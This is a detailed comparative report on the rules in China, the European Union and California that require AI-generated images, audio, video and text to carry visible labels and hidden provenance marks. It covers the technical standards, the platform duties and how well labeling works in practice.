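# AI content labeling rules in China, the European Union and the United States

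## The rules, whom they bind and when they took effect

AI content labeling rules require companies, and in some places ordinary users, to mark text, images, audio and video that artificial intelligence has generated or altered. China has had binding rules since January 2020 and tightened them in September 2025. The European Union's and California's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. The US federal government has mostly relied on promises from companies.

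The binding rules in China, the EU and California all require the provider, meaning the organisation that offers the AI system, to put a machine-readable mark in the file. The three have very different political systems, so this similarity raises the question of whether their rules are converging. Convergence could mean only that one set of marks will satisfy all three authorities, which is what a company publishing in all three places wants to know. It could also mean that the three governments want the marks for the same purpose. That is a much stronger claim, because an identifier that helps a reader spot a fake can also help the police trace its source.

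To see how the duties are divided, suppose an advertising agency uses an image generator to make a photorealistic picture of a famous actress holding a client's new phone, which she has never touched. The agency downloads the file and posts it on social networks in Shanghai, Berlin and Los Angeles.

### The marks

A visible label is a notice that a person can see or hear without needing software to read it, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture or a spoken notice before a recording. People can often crop the label out of a picture.

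Hidden marks are meant to be read by machines, and people do not notice them. The simplest kind is metadata, which is data that a file stores alongside its content. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), a staff analysis of a California bill, gives the example of a photograph whose metadata records the camera, the time and the precise location. Metadata can therefore expose personal information about whoever made the file. It is also easy to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture but not its metadata.

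A watermark here means an imperceptible signal embedded in the pixels, sound or text. It can survive some copying that strips metadata, but the committee's staff call the technique immature because ordinary compression and editing software can destroy a watermark, and someone can run a genuine photograph through an AI system to have it falsely marked as AI-generated.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry body founded in 2021. Its open standard is also called C2PA. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. Software that follows the standard writes this record into the file's metadata, ties it to a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the result cryptographically. Readers can then check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered the file since. The signature does not show that the content is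 true, and removing the metadata also removes the signed record.

### China

China's first rules covered only audio and video. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued these provisions on online audio-video services in 2019 with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator, and they took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 11 required "prominent" labels on non-authentic material made with deep learning or virtual reality but set no technical standard for prominence, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a study of how the regime works in practice. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from 1 March 2022, extended labelling duties to platforms, the services on which users publish and share content. A platform that discovered unlabelled synthetic information had to label it before transmitting it further.

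The present design dates from the deep synthesis provisions of 2022. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulators' term for using algorithms such as deep learning to generate or alter content. The internet regulator issued the provisions with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. They extended the rules to text, images and virtual scenes, and split the marking duty in two. All synthetic content must carry hidden marks (Article 16), but visible labels are compulsory only where the public might be confused or misled (Article 17).

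The 2025 Measures add detail to that design and leave the earlier provisions in force. The same three bodies and the broadcasting regulator signed them on 7 March 2025, according to the notice that opens the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They were published a week later and took effect on 1 September 2025. They no longer list particular technologies and apply to any information that AI generates or synthesises. They also require service providers to follow mandatory national standards, which gives legal force to GB 45438-2025, a technical standard that covers such matters as the dimensions of visible labels and how to write metadata into different file formats. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes it as the country's first mandatory national standard on AI.

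Under the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), another translation of the same text, providers must apply the marks. App stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labeling materials before listing it. Platforms must look for marks and add notices of their own. Users who publish synthetic content must declare it. The agency in Shanghai must therefore declare the picture of the actress when it posts it, and a teenager who posted it as a joke would have to do the same. Article 10 also forbids any organisation or individual to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the marks, or to supply tools for doing so.

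*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* treats Seedance 2.0, a video generator that the Chinese technology company ByteDance offers to overseas users, as outside the territorial reach of the Chinese rules. Its videos carry no visible label by default, and people in China can still access the generator through a virtual private network.

### The European Union

The EU's marking rules are part of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that synthetic images, audio, video and text carry a machine-readable marking and are detectable as artificial. Tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged are exempt.

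Article 50(4) binds deployers, the organisations and professionals that use an AI system. They must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone bears editorial responsibility. Special disclosure rules apply to artistic, satirical and fictional works.

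The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) use examples to explain who counts as a deployer. When an advertising agency uses AI to make an advertisement, the agency is a deployer, but its individual designers are not. A client that commissions the advertisement is not a deployer either, if it does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI. An agency in Los Angeles that directs the advertisement at viewers in Berlin has the same duty as one in Berlin. A private person who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons has no duty under Article 50(4), even after posting it on social media, but the provider of the tool must still mark the file. Article 50 also applies to systems released under an open-source licence.

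The EU differs most from China in how it treats platforms. A service that only transmits other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the AI Act gives it no labeling duty. The guidelines "strongly encourage" platforms to preserve marks and help people detect synthetic content, but they don't change any duties platforms may have under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

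The guidelines are not binding. The Commission approved their text on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The EU Code is voluntary too. Six independent experts drafted it in a process that began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants, and it appeared on 10 June 2026. One section covers marking by providers and the other covers labeling by deployers. The European Commission's page on the Code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, presents signing as a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, with enforcement focused on whether signatories keep their commitments. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, were to assess the Code's adequacy after publication. A company that declines to sign has the same duties under Article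 50 and must prove compliance by other means.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers more time for systems already on the market by then. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, this extension covered the marking duty in Article 50(2) and ran until 2 December 2026. Deployers got no extension for labeling deepfakes. In the four months between those dates, an agency using an older image generator might have had to label the picture of the actress even though the generator's provider could still leave it unmarked.

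### California

California enacted its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024 and has rewritten it twice since, including through AB 853 in October 2025. As amended by AB 853, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applied to providers whose systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users and were publicly accessible in the state. They had to embed a hidden mark in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible label, and supply a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that the Act does not cover text.

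That version took effect on 2 August 2026 and lasted 59 days, until SB 1000 became law on 30 September and applied at once. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the new law abolishes the one-million-user threshold, so a start-up with a few hundred users now has the same core duty as Google. The law also removes the visible-label option but keeps the hidden mark. The exemption for entertainment services now covers only video games without user-generated content, and systems designed primarily as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until January 2029. Compliance advice from before October 2026 is unreliable on these points.

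Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, defended removing the visible label by arguing that such labels lead people to assume that anything without one is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group that otherwise welcomed much of the bill, replied that a visible label is the quickest way for a consumer to learn where something came from. Both arguments appear in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and both can be true, because a label on one picture can inform viewers but also lead them to trust an unlabeled one. The legislature sided with Becker, moving California away from China's approach, which still requires visible labels on potentially confusing content.

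AB 853 added duties that have yet to begin. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect standardised provenance data and show it to users. From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host systems that fail to place the required marks. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build provenance marking into new devices. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 853* (2025) records that the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill, arguing that it came before the tools for compliance were widely available. The long lead times partly address that objection.

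The platform rules may already have changed again. The governor's announcement of 30 September, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), also lists a measure that prohibits deleting digital watermarks and gives people access to metadata. The description fits AB 2713, a bill on platform duties that Morgan Lewis reported as pending in August. Platforms preparing for January should check the final text of AB 2713 as well as AB 853.

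California's Transparency Act itself requires nothing of the agency in Los Angeles, because it regulates the companies that build, host and distribute the technology, not the people who use it. New York, however, has required conspicuous disclosure of synthetic performers in advertising since 9 June 2026, according to Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026).

### Washington

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to develop provenance data, watermarking or both for AI-generated audio and visual content, but not text, and tools for checking whether a file came from their own systems. A year later, California's SB 942 made much the same measures law, also without covering text, though the similarity alone does not prove that its drafters borrowed from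 the commitments.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on watermarking and authenticating content, but did not require private companies to label content. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Guidance on synthetic content from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, remains available. Starling Lab describes it as non-binding but increasingly cited in state statutes. As of May 2026, Starling Lab listed only one enacted federal law in the field, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires the removal of non-consensual intimate images and does not deal with labels. The COPIED Act, which would direct NIST to set standards for provenance and watermarking, was still pending.

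Efforts to override state AI laws have come from both Congress and the president. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a provider that ignores the Transparency Act in the hope of a federal override is taking a risk. California has also kept legislating. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives joined the president in Washington to endorse industry self-regulation in the last days of September, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding on the state's latest AI bills.

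### Influence between California and the EU

AB 853 delayed the effective date of SB 942 from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. Commentaries in the National Law Review and on LexBlog attribute the delay to alignment with the AI Act. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses notes the delay without explaining it, so the motive is the lawyers' interpretation, but it seems unlikely that the dates match by accident.

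Influence also ran the other way, from California to the EU. In Senator Josh Becker's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, whose title gives the date a day early, Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess credit the California law with an "instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate their rules. The three chaired the working group on marking and detection for the EU Code, so they were in a position to know, but they were also praising the law in its author's own press release. Their statement is good evidence that the Code borrowed from California on hidden marks. It is no evidence about visible labels, because their group did not write the Code's section on deployers and the California Act has no equivalent to that section.

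China's role is harder to determine. Its division between visible labels and hidden marks was in force by January 2023, before either the AI Act or SB 942 became law, so it cannot derive from them. The Measures cite only Chinese legislation as their basis, and neither the date change nor the chairs' statement is evidence of Chinese influence.

**Scope, actors and dates as of early December 2026**

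| Instrument | Content | Who has duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: the Measures and GB 45438-2025 | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Providers, app stores, platforms, users | 1 September 2025 |
| EU: Article 50(2) | Images, audio, video, text | Providers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU: Article 50(4) | Deepfakes; text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
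| EU Code (voluntary) | As Article 50(2) and 50(4) | Signatories | Published 10 June 2026 |
| California: AI Transparency Act | Images, video, audio | Providers | 2 August 2026 above one million monthly users; 30 September 2026 for all sizes |
| California: AB 853 additions | Images, video, audio | Large platforms and model-hosting sites; device makers | 1 January 2027; 1 January 2028 |
| US federal: White House commitments (voluntary) | Audio and visual content | Companies that signed up | 21 July 2023 |

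## Marking an image or video when it is generated

Suppose a provider offers the same image generator in Shanghai, Paris and Los Angeles, and a user in each city asks for a realistic picture of a city marathon. In Shanghai, the provider must normally add both a visible label and a hidden mark to the file. In Paris and Los Angeles, the provider only has to add the hidden mark, although the user in Paris may have to add a visible label before publishing the image.

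### Visible labels in China

Article 4 of the Measures, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires visible labels only when the service might confuse or mislead the public, a condition kept from the 2022 deep synthesis provisions. *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements*, from the news media standards body IPTC, quotes a China Daily report that labels are compulsory on all AI-generated content circulated online. That is accurate only if "labels" includes hidden marks.

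In practice the condition excludes little. An annex to GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), lists typical services that call for visible labels. The list includes chatbots, voice imitation, face swapping and text-to-image generation, and ends with any other service that generates or significantly alters information. The annex is not binding, and its Chinese wording leaves unclear whether every output of a listed service needs a label or only the outputs that could confuse people. A cartoon dragon might not need a label on the second reading, but the marathon picture needs one on both because people could take it for a photograph.

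The label on an image must be text in a legible font at an edge or corner. It must contain "AI" or 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), plus 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesised") or both, so "AI生成" is enough. The text's height must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side, which for the marathon picture is 0.05 × 1,080 = 54 pixels. Chinese characters are about as wide as they are tall, so at that height the standard's eight-character sample label, 人工智能生成合成, would be about 432 pixels long, more than a fifth of the picture's width.

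An earlier draft set a much lower minimum size. It would have accepted text 20 pixels high or a label covering 0.3% of the screen, according to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). Text with a fixed pixel height looks smaller as resolution rises, whereas text sized as a percentage of the image grows with it. A version of the marathon picture at twice the width and height therefore needs text 108 pixels high.

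The 54-pixel minimum also applies to a video of the same dimensions. The label must appear at an edge or corner of the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds at normal speed. Labels later in the video are optional. Audio needs either a spoken notice or the rhythm "short-long, short-short", which is Morse code for "AI". In text, the notice can appear at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between.

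Article 4 also requires the visible label in any file that users download, copy or export, so a notice on the generator's web page is not enough. Under Article 9, a provider may supply output without a visible label if the user asks for it, the user agreement states the user's own labeling duty, and the provider keeps logs. The provider is free to refuse, and Article 9 does not waive the hidden mark. The Measures contain no exception for art or satire, so a film-maker in Shanghai who wants a realistic image without a visible label has to request it under Article 9.

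### Visible labels in California and the EU

The California Legislature required the label in its short-lived visible-label option to be conspicuous, understandable to a reasonable person and, as far as technically feasible, extraordinarily difficult to remove, but set no wording or minimum size. The provider may still offer the user in Los Angeles such a label, but SB 1000 removed the requirement to do so.

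In the EU, the deployer is responsible for the visible label. If the user in Paris works for a sports magazine, the magazine is a deployer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the magazine cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because readers would need a tool to see it. The EU Code encourages providers to build in a button that adds a visible label, but the user chooses whether to use it.

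Under the AI Act, a picture is a deepfake only if it resembles something "existing", and the race in the marathon picture never happened. The guidelines interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, because realistic inventions can deceive people too. Under that interpretation, the marathon picture is a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. A deployer could reasonably challenge such a broad interpretation in court. The challenge would not help the magazine if the runners pass through recognisable Paris streets, because the picture would then resemble an existing place. Good faith would not help the magazine either, since the test does not depend on intent to deceive.

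Under the European Commission's published Code, the label's main visual element must be the capital letters "AI", or the local equivalent where national language law rules out English. People must be able to recognise the label at once, without clicking. The Code sets no minimum size and suggests placing the label in the top right corner. Deployers can use free EU icons, either a plain "AI" icon or one reading "AI GENERATED" or "AI MODIFIED". In user tests across several member states, icons with this added wording were significantly more noticeable and clearer than those without it.

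For video, the Code requires the label at the beginning, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. A two-second label on the opening frame could therefore satisfy the Chinese standard but not the Code.

The AI Act relaxes the rule for deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose them, but may do so where the notice does not spoil the work, for example in the credits of a film or on an exhibition leaflet. The exception is narrow under the guidelines. A humorous fake of a politician that criticises a policy can qualify, but purely informative or purely commercial content cannot. A deepfake that is both informative and creative must be labeled in full. The magazine therefore could not use the exception for a deepfake illustrating a race report.

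Media companies that sign the Code can rely on their existing editorial procedures to use the exemption for human-reviewed text. Other signatories must name the responsible person and describe how they organise the review, but they need not document the review of each article. The magazine's editor could approve an AI-written race report and print it unlabeled, but the picture beside it would still need a label.

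Minor edits to real photographs, such as colour correction, red-eye removal and face blurring, are also exempt from the provider's marking duty and usually from the deployer's labeling duty. Replacing a face does trigger the marking duty, as does inserting a person in a way that changes the picture's meaning.

### What the hidden mark must contain

GB 45438-2025 specifies a metadata field whose name contains "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The field's "Label" entry is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be and 3 if someone suspects that it is. The provider also enters its name or code and a unique number for the file. Two more entries hold the name of the platform that distributes the content and the number that platform gives the file. Until a platform fills these in, the provider repeats its own details there.

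China does not require watermarks. Article 5 of the Measures encourages them, and the Standardization Administration of China's standard permits them but, according to an annex, sets no requirements for them. China's guideline on digital watermarking, GB/T 45909-2025, is also recommended rather than mandatory. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that mandatory standards carry the prefix GB and recommended ones GB/T.

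California's Act, as it took effect in August, requires the hidden mark to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. The mark must also be extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Metadata alone is poorly suited to that requirement, so a cautious provider would add a watermark containing the link, although the Act does not mention watermarks. SB 1000 may change the four required items, so its final text is worth checking.

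The EU Code requires two layers of marking for images, audio and video. Signatories must state in the metadata that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, sign and time-stamp that statement, and embed a watermark in the content itself. According to the Code, no single technique yet meets all four of the AI Act's requirements: effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. The Act itself does not require two layers, and a provider may use one technique alone if it can prove that it is good enough. Plain text cannot hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) needs no mark at all.

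**Hidden marks for the marathon picture**

| | China: GB 45438-2025 | EU Code | California: the Act as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that AI made it | Required | Required | Not among the four items |
| Provider's name | Required (name or code) | Encouraged | Required |
| System name and version | No field | Name encouraged, model version optional | Required |
| Time | No field | Required where the system has a clock | Required |
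| Unique number | Required | Not mentioned | Required |
| Digital signature | Optional integrity code | Required | Not mentioned |
| Watermark | Encouraged by the Measures | Required | Not mentioned, but the mark must be hard to remove |

### How a C2PA signature works

The Code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC says that only C2PA meets the Code's terms for signed metadata. IPTC develops metadata standards itself, so it has a stake in the question, but C2PA does have unusually broad support. Information Age's *Big tech rallies around AI labelling standard* described Google, Meta and OpenAI all moving towards C2PA within about a week in 2024.

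C2PA calls its signed record a manifest. For the marathon picture, the generator would build one as follows:

1. It writes a set of statements, known as assertions. One records that an AI model created the picture, and others can give details such as the time.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. The calculation skips the space reserved for the manifest, and the generator stores the result as another assertion.
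3. It hashes each assertion and lists these hashes in a summary called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the provider's private key, a secret number that only the provider should hold. It attaches a certificate in which an outside authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to the provider. A separate time-stamping service can certify when the signature was made.
5. It writes the assertions, the claim and the signature into the file.

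The magazine's picture desk can then check the file with software that tests the signature using the public key and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on its list of trusted authorities. The software also recalculates the hashes of the assertions and the image and compares them with the recorded ones, which would reveal a mismatch if someone had retouched a runner's face or rewritten the statement about AI. A forger could replace the whole manifest and sign a new one, but could not sign as the provider without the provider's private key.

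The Code's term for this kind of metadata, "tamper-evident", is more accurate than "tamperproof", the term used by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A checker can detect changes to a manifest, but anyone can delete it.

An unsigned AIGC field gives much less assurance than signed metadata because it cannot prove who wrote it, when they wrote it or whether it belongs to that image. Anyone with a metadata editor can write "1" and a rival company's name into the field of a genuine photograph.

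GB 45438-2025 reserves space for an optional integrity code, but its example is weak. The annex describes a digital signature made with a hash algorithm and prints a string of 40 hexadecimal characters. That is the length of a plain hash from SHA-1, an old hash function, and much shorter than the signatures C2PA normally uses. If the string is a plain hash, a forger can alter the metadata and calculate a new one. The example also protects only the metadata, so someone could copy the whole field, including the code, into another picture. Providers could put a proper signature in the reserved space, but the standard does not require it.

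### Can one file satisfy all three?

The hidden marks can mostly coexist in one file. The provider would embed the watermark, write the AIGC field and then sign the C2PA manifest, because if the file changed after signing, it would no longer match the signed hash. The four items California requires fit in the manifest, and the Chinese file number could also serve as California's unique identifier. That number should not encode the user's identity, because the European Commission's guidelines say that marking should not involve processing information about the content's creator.

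China's GB 45438-2025 allows only one hidden metadata label per file. This probably bars only duplicate AIGC fields, but a strict regulator could count a C2PA manifest as a second label. The Measures also require platforms to add their own details to the metadata when they publish AI-generated content. This would normally break the C2PA hash, unless the provider had excluded that field from the hash or the platform signed a new manifest. The marathon picture could therefore satisfy all three regimes when it is generated but fail a C2PA check after a platform in Shanghai processes it.

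Designing one visible label for all three jurisdictions is harder. The EU's "AI GENERATED" icon lacks the Chinese word for "generated" or "synthesised", and China's sample label lacks the letters "AI". A bilingual label at least 54 pixels high, in the top right corner, could plausibly meet both sets of rules, and California's Act does not forbid it. A single file that is lawful in all three jurisdictions therefore looks possible in theory, though no authority appears to have approved one.

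Few customers in Los Angeles would want a visible label, so a provider is more likely to produce a visibly labeled version for Shanghai and a version with only the hidden marks for Paris and Los Angeles. The magazine would then have to add the EU icon. Article 9 does not remove the need for two versions, because it applies only when a user asks for unlabeled output.

### Who has signed the EU Code

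The European Commission's (2026) list of organisations that have signed the Code, updated on 18 November, contains 266 names, up from about 190 at the end of July. The section for providers has 103 signatories and the section for deployers has 219, so 56 organisations have signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs have signed the providers' section. Midjourney and xAI, which both offer image generators, are not on the list. Adobe is not on it either, although it helped to lead the creation of the C2PA standard.

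Google already uses both of the Code's layers, with C2PA metadata and its own watermark, SynthID. It signed the Code with reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026), Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get clear context. A bilingual label on the marathon picture would be a small example.

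None of the leading Chinese model developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent, has signed either section of the Code. Lenovo has signed both, but it is chiefly a computer maker, so its signature is weak evidence of what Chinese AI laboratories intend. Providers may lawfully decline to sign, but according to the European Commission's page on the Code, different national authorities will assess each non-signatory's measures individually. A Chinese provider that offered its generator in the EU with only the digitally unsigned AIGC field would have a weak case for compliance, because the AI Act requires marks to be robust and taking a screenshot removes that field.

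## Keeping, reading and showing the marks after publication

When people share the marathon picture, a platform in China must check it for marks and, if it finds none, judge whether AI made it. From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California will have to read and display marks, but they won't have to judge whether unmarked files were made by AI. The EU's AI Act does not require platforms to label AI content.

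### China: confirmed, possible and suspected content

The user in Shanghai uploads the picture to Rednote, a social network for photos, videos and short posts. Under Article 6 of the Chinese central government's Measures, Rednote must check the file's metadata for a hidden mark. The result determines which notice Rednote must put around the picture.

| What the platform finds | Category | What the notice tells viewers |
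|---|---|---|
| A hidden mark stating that AI made the content | Confirmed | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden mark, but the user declares AI content | Possible | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated |

Rednote must also write the category and details of its own into the file's metadata, as Inside Privacy (2025), a privacy law blog, explains. A platform that later receives the file can then see how Rednote classified it.

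The ranking has some odd results. If a user honestly declares that a picture is AI-generated, it gets only a "may be" label, whereas an unsigned metadata field, which anyone could have written, counts as confirmation. A copy that has lost its metadata but still shows "AI生成" in the corner is only labeled as suspected, unless the person who posts it declares that it is AI-generated.

Users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it and label it with the platform's labeling function, which the platform must provide and remind them about. The platform has a separate labeling duty, so neither can rely on the other to do the job. Under Article 13 of the Measures, government departments handle violations, including a user's failure to declare, but platforms also impose penalties under their user agreements. Rednote, for example, warns that it will restrict the distribution of undeclared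 AI content and may suspend or ban accounts for repeated or severe violations, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*.

The Measures don't expressly require a platform to preserve the provider's original mark. They forbid malicious deletion, but that probably doesn't cover a platform whose software drops metadata while processing uploads. The platform must also add its own entry, which partly makes up for this because the published file should still have a mark.

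### California: reading and displaying what is there

A platform in Los Angeles can still publish the picture without looking for marks. From 1 January 2027, social networks, file-sharing services, stand-alone search engines and messaging services that let users reach more than 100 people at once will have to look for marks if they have more than two million monthly users.

The text to follow is AB 2713, which became law on 30 September 2026 and rewrote the platform duties in AB 853 before they had begun. Under the final text, published by CalMatters (2026), a large platform must:

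- detect whether content on its service has provenance data embedded in it, attached to it or otherwise associated with it;
- show users clearly whether that data or a digital signature identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a device such as a camera, and name the system or device;
- let users inspect the data on the platform itself, through a link to another site or by downloading it;
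- avoid knowingly stripping the data or the signature from content that people upload, view or download, as far as technically feasible.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) let a platform meet the inspection duty by offering a download of the content with its data attached. Copyright owners objected that this would make piracy easier, according to the California Assembly's staff analysis *AB 2713* (2026). Platforms may now offer the data alone, in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content. This condition also makes it harder to pass off a fake by attaching a genuine camera record to it.

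A platform may ignore any mark that does not comply or interoperate with "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards-setting body, which narrows these duties considerably. The law does not name any specifications. C2PA metadata very probably qualifies, but a watermark that only its own provider can read probably does not. China's AIGC field is harder to classify. A national standards body issued its specification and the whole country uses it, but an American platform could argue that it is not widely adopted because hardly anyone outside China uses it.

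The other limit protects privacy. Platforms need not keep or display personal information, and the ban on stripping covers only signatures and any provenance data that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user. If a signed record contains both personal and other data, deleting the personal part can invalidate the signature. The EU Code, as quoted by IPTC, encourages providers to put sensitive details in a separate part of the metadata, which would also make the California duty easier to meet.

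AB 2713 does not specify what platforms should show when a signature fails its check. The marathon picture could arrive in Los Angeles with a signature that fails after a platform in Shanghai has added its own entry. A careful platform would report both that the record attributes the picture to an AI system and that the file has changed since the provider signed it.

California has no equivalent of China's "suspected" notice and requires no declaration from users. If a picture arrives without any marks, the platform has no duty to work out where it came from. It may still have to tell viewers that the picture has no provenance data, because the interface must show whether such data exists. Viewers could then take the absence of an AI record as a sign that the picture is genuine, a problem similar to the one Senator Becker raised about visible labels. Camera makers' duties from 2028 should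 help a little, since real photographs from new devices will have a record by default, though older photographs will still lack one.

### The EU: no general duty on platforms

The magazine in Paris posts its picture, with the EU icon on it, on a social network. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* confirms that hosting services fall outside the rules, so Article 50 does not require the network to read the hidden mark, preserve it or add a notice. A network that offers its own image generator must, as its provider, mark the generator's output, but this gives it no duty towards pictures made elsewhere.

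If a reader reposts the picture for private purposes and the copy lacks the icon, nobody has to restore the label. The magazine has already met its obligation, the reader is not a deployer, and the network has no duty under Article 50.

The Digital Services Act closes part of this gap, but only for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the systemic risks they create, such as harm to elections, and take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deepfakes and an easy way for users to indicate them among the possible steps, but a service may choose other measures if they deal with the risk. The duty concerns a service's overall handling of a risk, so one unlabeled picture of a marathon would hardly be a breach by itself, although repeatedly ignoring political deepfakes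 might be.

### Who can check a mark

In California, every provider covered by the Act must offer a free tool that lets readers check a picture without relying on the platform. SB 1000 renamed it from an "AI detection tool" to a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool only has to check whether a file came from that provider's own system. It doesn't have to detect AI-made files in general.

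Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the tool must accept an uploaded file or a web address, and other software must be able to query it directly. It reports the provenance data it finds. SB 1000 kept the four items that the hidden mark must convey and added a fifth, whether the system created or altered the content. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing and colour changes do not count as alteration. Providers may limit access to prevent malicious use. They may also send users to a suitable third-party tool, which Morrison Foerster notes is now explicitly allowed. The third-party option should help the start-ups that SB 1000 brought under the Act.

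The tool may not reveal personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed after a warning that nobody can remove the information from copies already in circulation. The provider may keep personal information from the files people check only as far as the Act makes it strictly necessary.

Signatories to the EU Code make a similar commitment. According to IPTC, they can publish a specification for others to build into software, release their own software or run an online service, as long as the public can check content for free. They must also present the results clearly and include any other information found in the metadata or watermark.

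Both arrangements leave the reader unsure whose tool to use. Fact-checkers currently upload a picture to one provider's service after another, because a negative result from Google's tool doesn't show whether OpenAI's system made the picture. The Code therefore requires signatories to make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common industry standard that routes queries to the right detector, so that a fact-checker submits the picture only once. Or they can place a publicly readable signpost in the content that identifies which detector to use.

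Either method would save a great deal of work, but wouldn't help with a picture that has lost its marks or one from a provider that has not signed. Midjourney and xAI, for example, are not committed to joining. The deadline also falls a month after California's platform duties begin, so platforms there will start without a shared way to read the different watermarks. If the Code produces a widely adopted standard, California's platforms may have to read marks they can now ignore.

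In China, the Measures do not require a public tool for checking marks. Anyone with the original file can read the AIGC field with ordinary metadata software, but most people see only the platform's notice and have to trust it.

### How well labeling works in practice

Whether a test of a Western service can measure legal compliance depends on which rules applied to that service at the time. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) collected the major platforms' labeling practices ten months before Article 50 and California's Act took effect. An unlabeled picture found then could reveal a weakness in a company's voluntary labeling but not a breach of either law. Even a test from autumn 2026 could mislead, because the rules applied later to smaller generators in California and older systems in the EU, and no test can yet measure compliance with California's platform rules.

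China's platforms have had their duties since September 2025. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, Zilan Qian's review for the Oxford China Policy Lab, covers roughly the first ten months. Qian draws on personal observation, other researchers' findings, and figures from companies and officials. The review is not a statistical audit and gives no overall rate of unlabeled content.

In February 2026 a researcher from the publication ChinaTalk found many unlabeled AI-generated videos on Rednote. In early June Qian still found many on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels, although a new government campaign had begun. These were videos that a person could recognise as AI-generated, so the findings leave out convincing fakes, which matter most. They still reflect badly on the platforms, which had failed to label videos that an attentive viewer could spot.

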